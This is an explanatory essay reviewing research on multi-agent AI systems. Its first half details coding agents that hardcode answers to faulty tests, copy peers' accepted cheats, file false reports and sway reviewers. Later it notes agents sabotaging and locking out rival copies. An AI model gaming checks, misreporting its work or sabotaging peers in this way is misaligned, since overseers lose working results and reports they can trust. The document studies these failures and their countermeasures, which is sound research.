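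Agents also copied a cheat that nobody had approved, at a rate of 64 per cent. Seeing the code raised the rate by 58 percentage points, more than the sentence about acceptance did. Most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected, so permission cannot fully explain the copying.

A teammate's cheating code shows an agent both how to cheat and that a peer has done it. Vaid's fourth experiment separated these influences by presenting the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own. Attributing the cheat to a teammate increased copying somewhat, but most agents copied it without that attribution. In another experiment, a chat message from the cheater endorsing the cheat had no effect; 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message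 and 54 without it.

Vaid describes acceptance by the automated check as the source of a group norm. For this model, a working technique combined with the grader's permission explains the results better than a norm among peers does. One result is evidence against the role of technique, since an unattributed piece of working code raised cheating by lone agents only from 7 to 20 per cent. But the small increase may be due more to the code used than to a flaw in the explanation, because agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often (48 of 84) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84).

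Giving agents a second problem also helps separate the explanations, because code that games one test is useless against a different one. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record, so something more general than the code had carried over. The gap was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, at 39 per cent compared with 32. In the networks, where the cheat carried no label of approval, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

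Vaid also examined the internals of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe that detects statements permitting cheating. On a scale where 0 is an agent working alone and 1 is an agent with explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this only weakly supports the permission explanation.

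In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. Any agent can pick the cheaper supplier, so the models had no technique to learn from a peer's example. When enforcement was weak, news that the authorities had fined another company raised compliance from 8 to 92 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two of the 12 models.

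What happens to peers can therefore change agents' behaviour without teaching them a technique. But a fine shows both that others disapprove and that the authorities enforce the rule, and the experiment does not show which of these the agents responded to. The DeepMind agent that called the warning a bluff was reasoning about enforcement. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in a security incident disclosed in August 2026, agents gave as a reason to continue that their peers were doing the same. Anderson cautions that the strength of this influence is unclear.

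### A randomised test with a much smaller effect

A second study from November 2026, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), found that a cheating peer made far less difference. The researchers approached the question as criminologists. People who break rules tend to have friends who do too, but it is hard to tell whether their friends influenced them or they chose friends who were already like them. With AI agents, researchers can rule out the second explanation by assigning teammates at random.

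Ozer and colleagues formed 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth whose messages the researchers scripted. Each of the three had its own programming task with one faulty test. After all three had run their tests once, the scripted peer said in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone does it, said that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or said nothing.

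In the main registered result, 66.2 per cent of agents cheated after the peer admitted cheating, compared with 62.9 per cent when the peer was silent. The honest message lowered the rate to 55.7 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant when the researchers compared agents of the same model on the same task, but the averages obscure most of the interesting detail.

| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer | Passed the faulty test before the peer spoke |
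|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The cheating peer led 14 more agents to cheat, out of 420, and 12 of those 14 ran DeepSeek. The honest peer kept 30 agents from cheating, 20 of them also running DeepSeek. Ozer and colleagues conclude that peers matter only while an agent is still deciding. That explains the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually cheated on its first attempt and never opened the message, but not the result for Gemini, which rarely cheated on its first attempt, nearly always read the message, and then cheated whatever the peer had done.

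The honest peer's effect on DeepSeek is good evidence that a peer's message can matter for reasons other than the technique it passes on. The honest message showed that an agent could leave a test failing and say so, and it contained no method for cheating. Agents that cheated after the dishonest message were more likely to call cheating normal, at 13.7 per cent compared with 3.4 per cent. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites". But an agent's stated reason may not be its actual one, and Vaid found that a cheater's endorsement had no effect on a different model.

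Several features of the two designs probably explain why their results differ so much:

- *Room for an increase.* The two Claude models never cheated, and the other five already cheated so often that they could raise the overall rate by only 8.6 points. The 3.3-point rise is more than a third of that.
- *The instructions.* Ozer and colleagues told every agent that the system accepts a task when all its tests pass, much like the sentence that raised cheating to 44 per cent in Vaid's study. They added that the agent had already failed three times. They forbade changes to the test file but did not expressly forbid code written for one test input, as Vaid did. Vaid tested GPT-5.6 Sol too, and there an accepted cheat did raise its rate of cheating.
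- *What the peer supplied.* Vaid's agents could read working code for their own problem, with the system's verdict attached. Ozer and colleagues' agents got at most a short chat message about a different task, and a fifth of those who were sent one never read it.

Ozer and colleagues also found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the three unscripted agents. DeepSeek agents who read a post by another unscripted agent cheated in 30 of 46 cases, compared with 15 of 25 among those who could have read one but didn't. This is a weak test, because only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything. The result suggests that cheating spreads little through a chat where agents rarely post. It doesn't apply to shared libraries like those in the DeepMind swarm and Vaid's teams, where the system published each agent's work automatically, so cheating could spread even if no agent mentioned it.

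### When honest work crowds out the cheats

Whether a cheat becomes more or less common in a shared library also depends on how much honest work appears beside it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a condition for this. Let x be the share of accepted submissions that are cheats, and suppose each agent reads k accepted submissions before writing its own. Let θ be the chance that an agent submits a successful cheat after reading exactly one cheat, and u the chance that it does so after reading none.

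While cheats are rare, an agent comes across one with a probability of about k × x, so about k × x × θ of the new submissions are successful cheats and about u are successful honest ones. Dividing the first by the second gives

x in the next round ≈ R × x, where R = k × θ / u

R is an amplification factor for the behaviour. If agents read five submissions and θ is 0.1, an easy set of problems with u = 0.8 gives R = 0.63, and the cheating dies out. A hard set with u = 0.2 gives R = 2.5, and it spreads. The agents can be equally willing to cheat in both cases.

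This may be part of what happened in the DeepMind swarm. The 37 problems solved in the first hour were presumably the easier ones, so the library would have been receiving few new honest proofs when the false ones arrived. The formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example, so it does not fit Vaid's teams, where a third cheated without one in the first round.

Hu and colleagues tested whether cheating spreads through accepted work by first training some agents until they cheated. Untrained agents read accepted code that the cheating agents had written for other tasks, then wrote their own. In later steps, each agent read only the work of the untrained agent before it. On hard problems, the cheating sometimes continued after the original cheater was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and one kind of cheat, the cheating increased from step to step, and code comments justifying it became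 more frequent and more persuasive.

Their ranking of models differs sharply from Vaid's. After reading ten examples from one of the trained agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 per cent, Claude Opus 5 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 less than 1 per cent. A low figure can mean that a model refuses to cheat or that it fails to recognise or carry out the method. The rate can also change with the situation. GPT-5.5 cheated about a quarter of the time when it failed at first and then got to revise its code. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in the two November studies is therefore good evidence about that version on those tasks, but not about Anthropic's models in general.

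### Warnings, reviewers and reports

Objections can reduce cheating if the system has not already marked the cheat as accepted. In Vaid's experiments, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents when the record had no labels. In another experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after such a warning when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted". With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 after a warning from one objector and 2 after warnings from two. In the networks of 256, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without them.

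Where an objection appears may matter as much as what it contains. A note that an honest agent placed in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference. Adding a one-line notice that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater helped more, lowering copying from 96 to 68 per cent. The DeepMind objectors could not add such a notice.

A stricter reviewer only partly solves the problem. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Systems should probably hide rejected work, although Vaid has not tested whether that stops the spread. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before the system labels any work as accepted, which would keep most cheats from getting that label.

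Reviewers are open to the same influence as the agents they check. Hu and colleagues found that AI reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the automated tests. A reviewer should therefore judge the work before it sees the test results. Even reviewers that let almost no cheats through rejected some honest solutions.

Agents given the power to report or penalise one another, as the DeepMind case seems to call for, may misuse it. In the experiments in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents trained to misbehave filed mostly false reports, which made a simple reporting system ineffective. A report is more useful if it includes evidence that someone else can test, such as the file Prover-rho produced to demonstrate the flaw. That file came too late to save any of the problems, but a person or program with the authority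 to act could have run it, cancelled the false results and reopened the problems.

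## Teams compared with a single agent

Agents can spread useful methods through a shared library as easily as cheats, which is one of the better reasons to expect groups of them to do well. In August 2026, Anthropic tried this by having 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had the same prompt and its own virtual computer, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which ones were valid and new.

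The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Anthropic also ran agents that searched separate sections of the code without communicating, which found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with about 310,000 for the independent agents.

Much of this advantage came from the group's freedom to search anywhere. The independent agents had to stay in each project's core code, while the group found about half of its flaws elsewhere. If only the flaws in the core code count, the group's token use rises to about 200,000 per flaw. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this basis. The group still appears to use somewhat fewer tokens per flaw, but 21 flaws are too few to be sure of a difference of that size.

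Only 12 flaws were found by both searches. The group missed nine that the independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. An organisation that wants to find the most flaws should therefore probably use both methods. The agents in the group also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic reports no run in which independent agents could choose where to search, so it is unclear how much of the group's success came from communication and how much from its freedom to look for easy targets.

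This task suits a group because it divides into many separate parts. If an agent overlooks a flaw in one file, that doesn't harm the work of agents on other files. A reported flaw is also fairly easy to check, often by running the program on an input that triggers it. The DeepMind swarm also had both advantages, but it lost the second when an agent found a way to fool the checker.

### Building something together

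Anthropic had other groups build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser, a task whose parts depended on one another. Each group had 10 to 80 agents and worked for 12 hours. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that the agents merged. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written. Files in which the agent had written more counted for more. A score of zero means the agent shared no files.

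| Model | Pull requests | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | The share merged fell steeply as groups grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 requests and closed few | Agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Agents merged most of them | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Agents merged most of them | Higher than for the other models with high merge rates |

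Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict mostly by keeping to their own files. People also divide software projects this way, but someone still has to make the parts fit together. These two models would look like good collaborators if judged by merge rate alone.

All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace unsuited to people. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Anthropic blames the quality partly on the models' poor taste in games, which a single agent would share. The groups coordinated badly, but Anthropic reports no game built by a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent would have built a better game.

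### What goes wrong in failed teams

If reinforcement were the main weakness of multi-agent systems, it would appear often in records of their failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 runs of seven frameworks into 14 types in three groups. The runs used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
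| System design | Disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking wrongly |

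System design accounted for over 40% of the failures, misalignment between agents for about a third, and verification for less than a quarter. None of the 14 failure types consists of one agent reinforcing another's error. Two of them, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, are closer to the opposite problem of agents influencing one another too little.

This counts against the idea that reinforcement causes most failures, but the classification has no labels for conformity or error cascades, so they can be present in the data under other names. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same scheme to groups that made forecasts. In one case, peer pressure eliminated a correct minority view, which is classified as a communication breakdown. In another, later agents turned thin evidence into a confident forecast, which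 is classified as inadequate checking.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) labeled sycophancy separately and found it extremely rare among 3,211 failed runs, which is stronger evidence that agents seldom fail by agreeing too readily. However, poor information sharing was also among the rarest labels, although it is a leading cause of failure in hidden-profile tasks. How often each kind of failure occurs evidently depends on the task and on whether each agent knows something different.

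### A controlled comparison

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (This is a different Kim from the one who measured correlated errors.) They gave every system the same tools and the same limit on total rounds of work, and tested four kinds of team:

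- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Decentralised: three agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks the results.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator does the same, but the agents can also message one another.

The table shows average success rates for a single agent and two kinds of team.

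| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Decentralised teams scored 35 per cent on web research and 66 per cent on office tasks, a little better than single agents on both. The results for software and command-line work come from only 20 problems each, so small differences in them mean little. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3 per cent, because large gains in finance cancelled out large losses in Minecraft.

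A question about a merger divides naturally among several agents, since one can read company filings while others look at the news and the effect on operations. Crafting a stone wall in Minecraft leaves less to divide, as it takes three steps: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft. Centralised teams assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could see both at once, and only the third agent did necessary work.

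### Three measures of amplified error

Kim and colleagues report two kinds of error amplification. The task-level factor is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The trace-level factor estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' text. The task-level factors in the table follow from the study's average success rates, though Kim and colleagues put them at about 1.1 to 1.3.

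| System | Success rate | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The figure of 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents already failed 53 per cent of the time. The trace-level figure is also hard to reconcile with its definition, because it is highest for agents that never communicate, and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for those agents. It also did not predict success on its own once they had allowed for other features of the teams.

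On a third measure, teams that debated or had an orchestrator made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents on average, a factor of about 0.77. A centralised team can therefore seem to quadruple error, leave it unchanged or reduce it, depending on the measure. The task-level factor is the relevant one for a buyer who wants to know whether the work gets done, and it is close to one for all but the independent teams.

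The independent teams did badly partly because nobody compared their members' answers. So these teams don't provide the baseline that a group should have to beat, which is a vote among agents working independently, and the study doesn't include one.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This makes sense, because a good agent leaves fewer errors to fix while the work of coordination stays the same. They call this their most robust finding, but their strictest statistical test supports only the claim that systems do better on tasks where single agents do better. In that test, the term for whether extra agents help less on those tasks has a p-value of 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. The 45 per cent figure is best treated as a rough guide.

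### Comparisons at equal cost

A team and a single agent can work under the same limits and still use different numbers of tokens. In the same study, a centralised team succeeded about as often as a single agent but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. It must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, enough for a single agent to try each task several times.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audits nine published studies to test whether teams still win when the single agent may answer repeatedly and take a vote. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one answer from a single agent, 53 no longer favoured the team. On average, teams scored about four percentage points lower than single agents given repeated answers or a matched budget.

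The audit includes the figures behind Choi, Zhu and Li's finding that most of debate's gain comes from the vote. Single answers were right 67.0 per cent of the time, debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7 per cent. The vote is also cheaper. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

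separate answers, where r is the share of an answer's total tokens that the model writes itself (the rest are the prompt). With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 10 + 10 = 20. A fair opponent for this debate would be a vote among 20 answers.

There is also a theoretical reason to favour the single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that one agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

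I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Summarising a document for a colleague cannot add facts to it and may lose some. But a model may overlook things in a long or cluttered text, and then a team that filters the text first could do better.

Tran and Kiela tested single agents and teams on questions that require several facts, giving both equal budgets of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. Single agents were best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. The strongest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these results are somewhat dated.

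The theorem assumes that one agent can see everything. In a team, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, messages can add information only if the agents have different evidence about the answer. Different evidence is not sufficient, however. In an experiment in the same paper, agents that debated with the facts divided among them did worse than random guessing.

### Teams of current models

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 200 tasks. In each task, the agents had to recreate a program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. Teams of agents using Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, scored higher than one Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. Samway and colleagues did not compare them at equal budgets, so the results do not show whether several attempts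 by one agent would have done as well.

Extra agents were useful for planning, which here meant exploring how the original program behaved. A lead agent that delegated only planning scored as well as one that also delegated the coding and testing, and it cost half as much. Cheaper planners also helped. A Sol lead with Luna planners achieved 47.5 per cent of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9 per cent of its extra cost. When the Luna workers wrote code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone.

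The difference resembles the one between Anthropic's two experiments. Planners bring back separate facts, which the lead can use or ignore, while pieces of code have to work together. (The advantage of planning depends on the task. When a project came with its file layout already fixed, delegating the coding was more useful.)

Letting the agents message one another while they worked did not raise scores. Scores stayed the same for Sol and Terra teams and fell by 4.4 to 7.1 points for Luna teams. Most messages were status reports to a lead that would receive the results anyway. Larger teams have more of this overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups.

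### The conditions that matter

The best-supported explanation for these differences is whether a task can be divided into parts. It accounts for the different results in finance and Minecraft, in the flaw search and the game, and in planning and coding. No team in these studies did well on a task whose steps had to be done in strict order.

Checkable results help, but they are not enough when a task cannot be divided among agents. In Minecraft, it is immediately clear whether an agent has crafted the right item, yet the teams still failed. Checkability matters more for keeping a good result than for producing one. A group that finds many flaws is useful only if someone can easily discard the false reports.

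Some kind of check between agents also seems important, since the independent teams did worst on five of the six tasks. The check does not have to be central, because decentralised teams succeeded about as often as centralised ones, and an orchestrator worsened results on command-line work.

The evidence on independence is more mixed. Independent work clearly helps, because one agent's failure doesn't affect the others. Independent errors should help too, but mixing models doesn't reliably produce them. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

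### Will better models solve the problem?

There is good evidence that newer models coordinate better. They merge their changes more reliably, and Mythos 5 did far better than other Claude models on hidden-profile tasks. Anthropic also told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage their rivals, but 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

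But capability and cooperation did not always improve together. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Sonnet 5 shared code more successfully than Mythos Preview. In the tests by Samway and colleagues, stronger models wrote longer messages to one another, but this did not raise their scores. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence. Cemri and colleagues likewise argue that better models will not be enough, because many failures come from how people design the system. They studied models that are now old, however, and a more capable agent can presumably work around some bad designs, such as an unclear instruction about when to stop.

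Better models also improve the single agent, so a team can make fewer mistakes every year and still lose its advantage if the single agent improves faster. Kim and colleagues tested three later models on web research. The best kind of team raised GPT-5.2's success rate only from 45 to 48 per cent, but raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36 to 50 per cent and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34 to 48 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of teams because it uses whichever of four kinds scored best. The results still suggest that teams can help capable models when a single agent has plenty of room to improve.

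A three-step job won't provide useful work for four agents, however much the models improve. But better models will encourage people to attempt larger projects. Samway and colleagues expect some of these to be too large for any single agent to keep track of, and the overhead of a team may then be justified.
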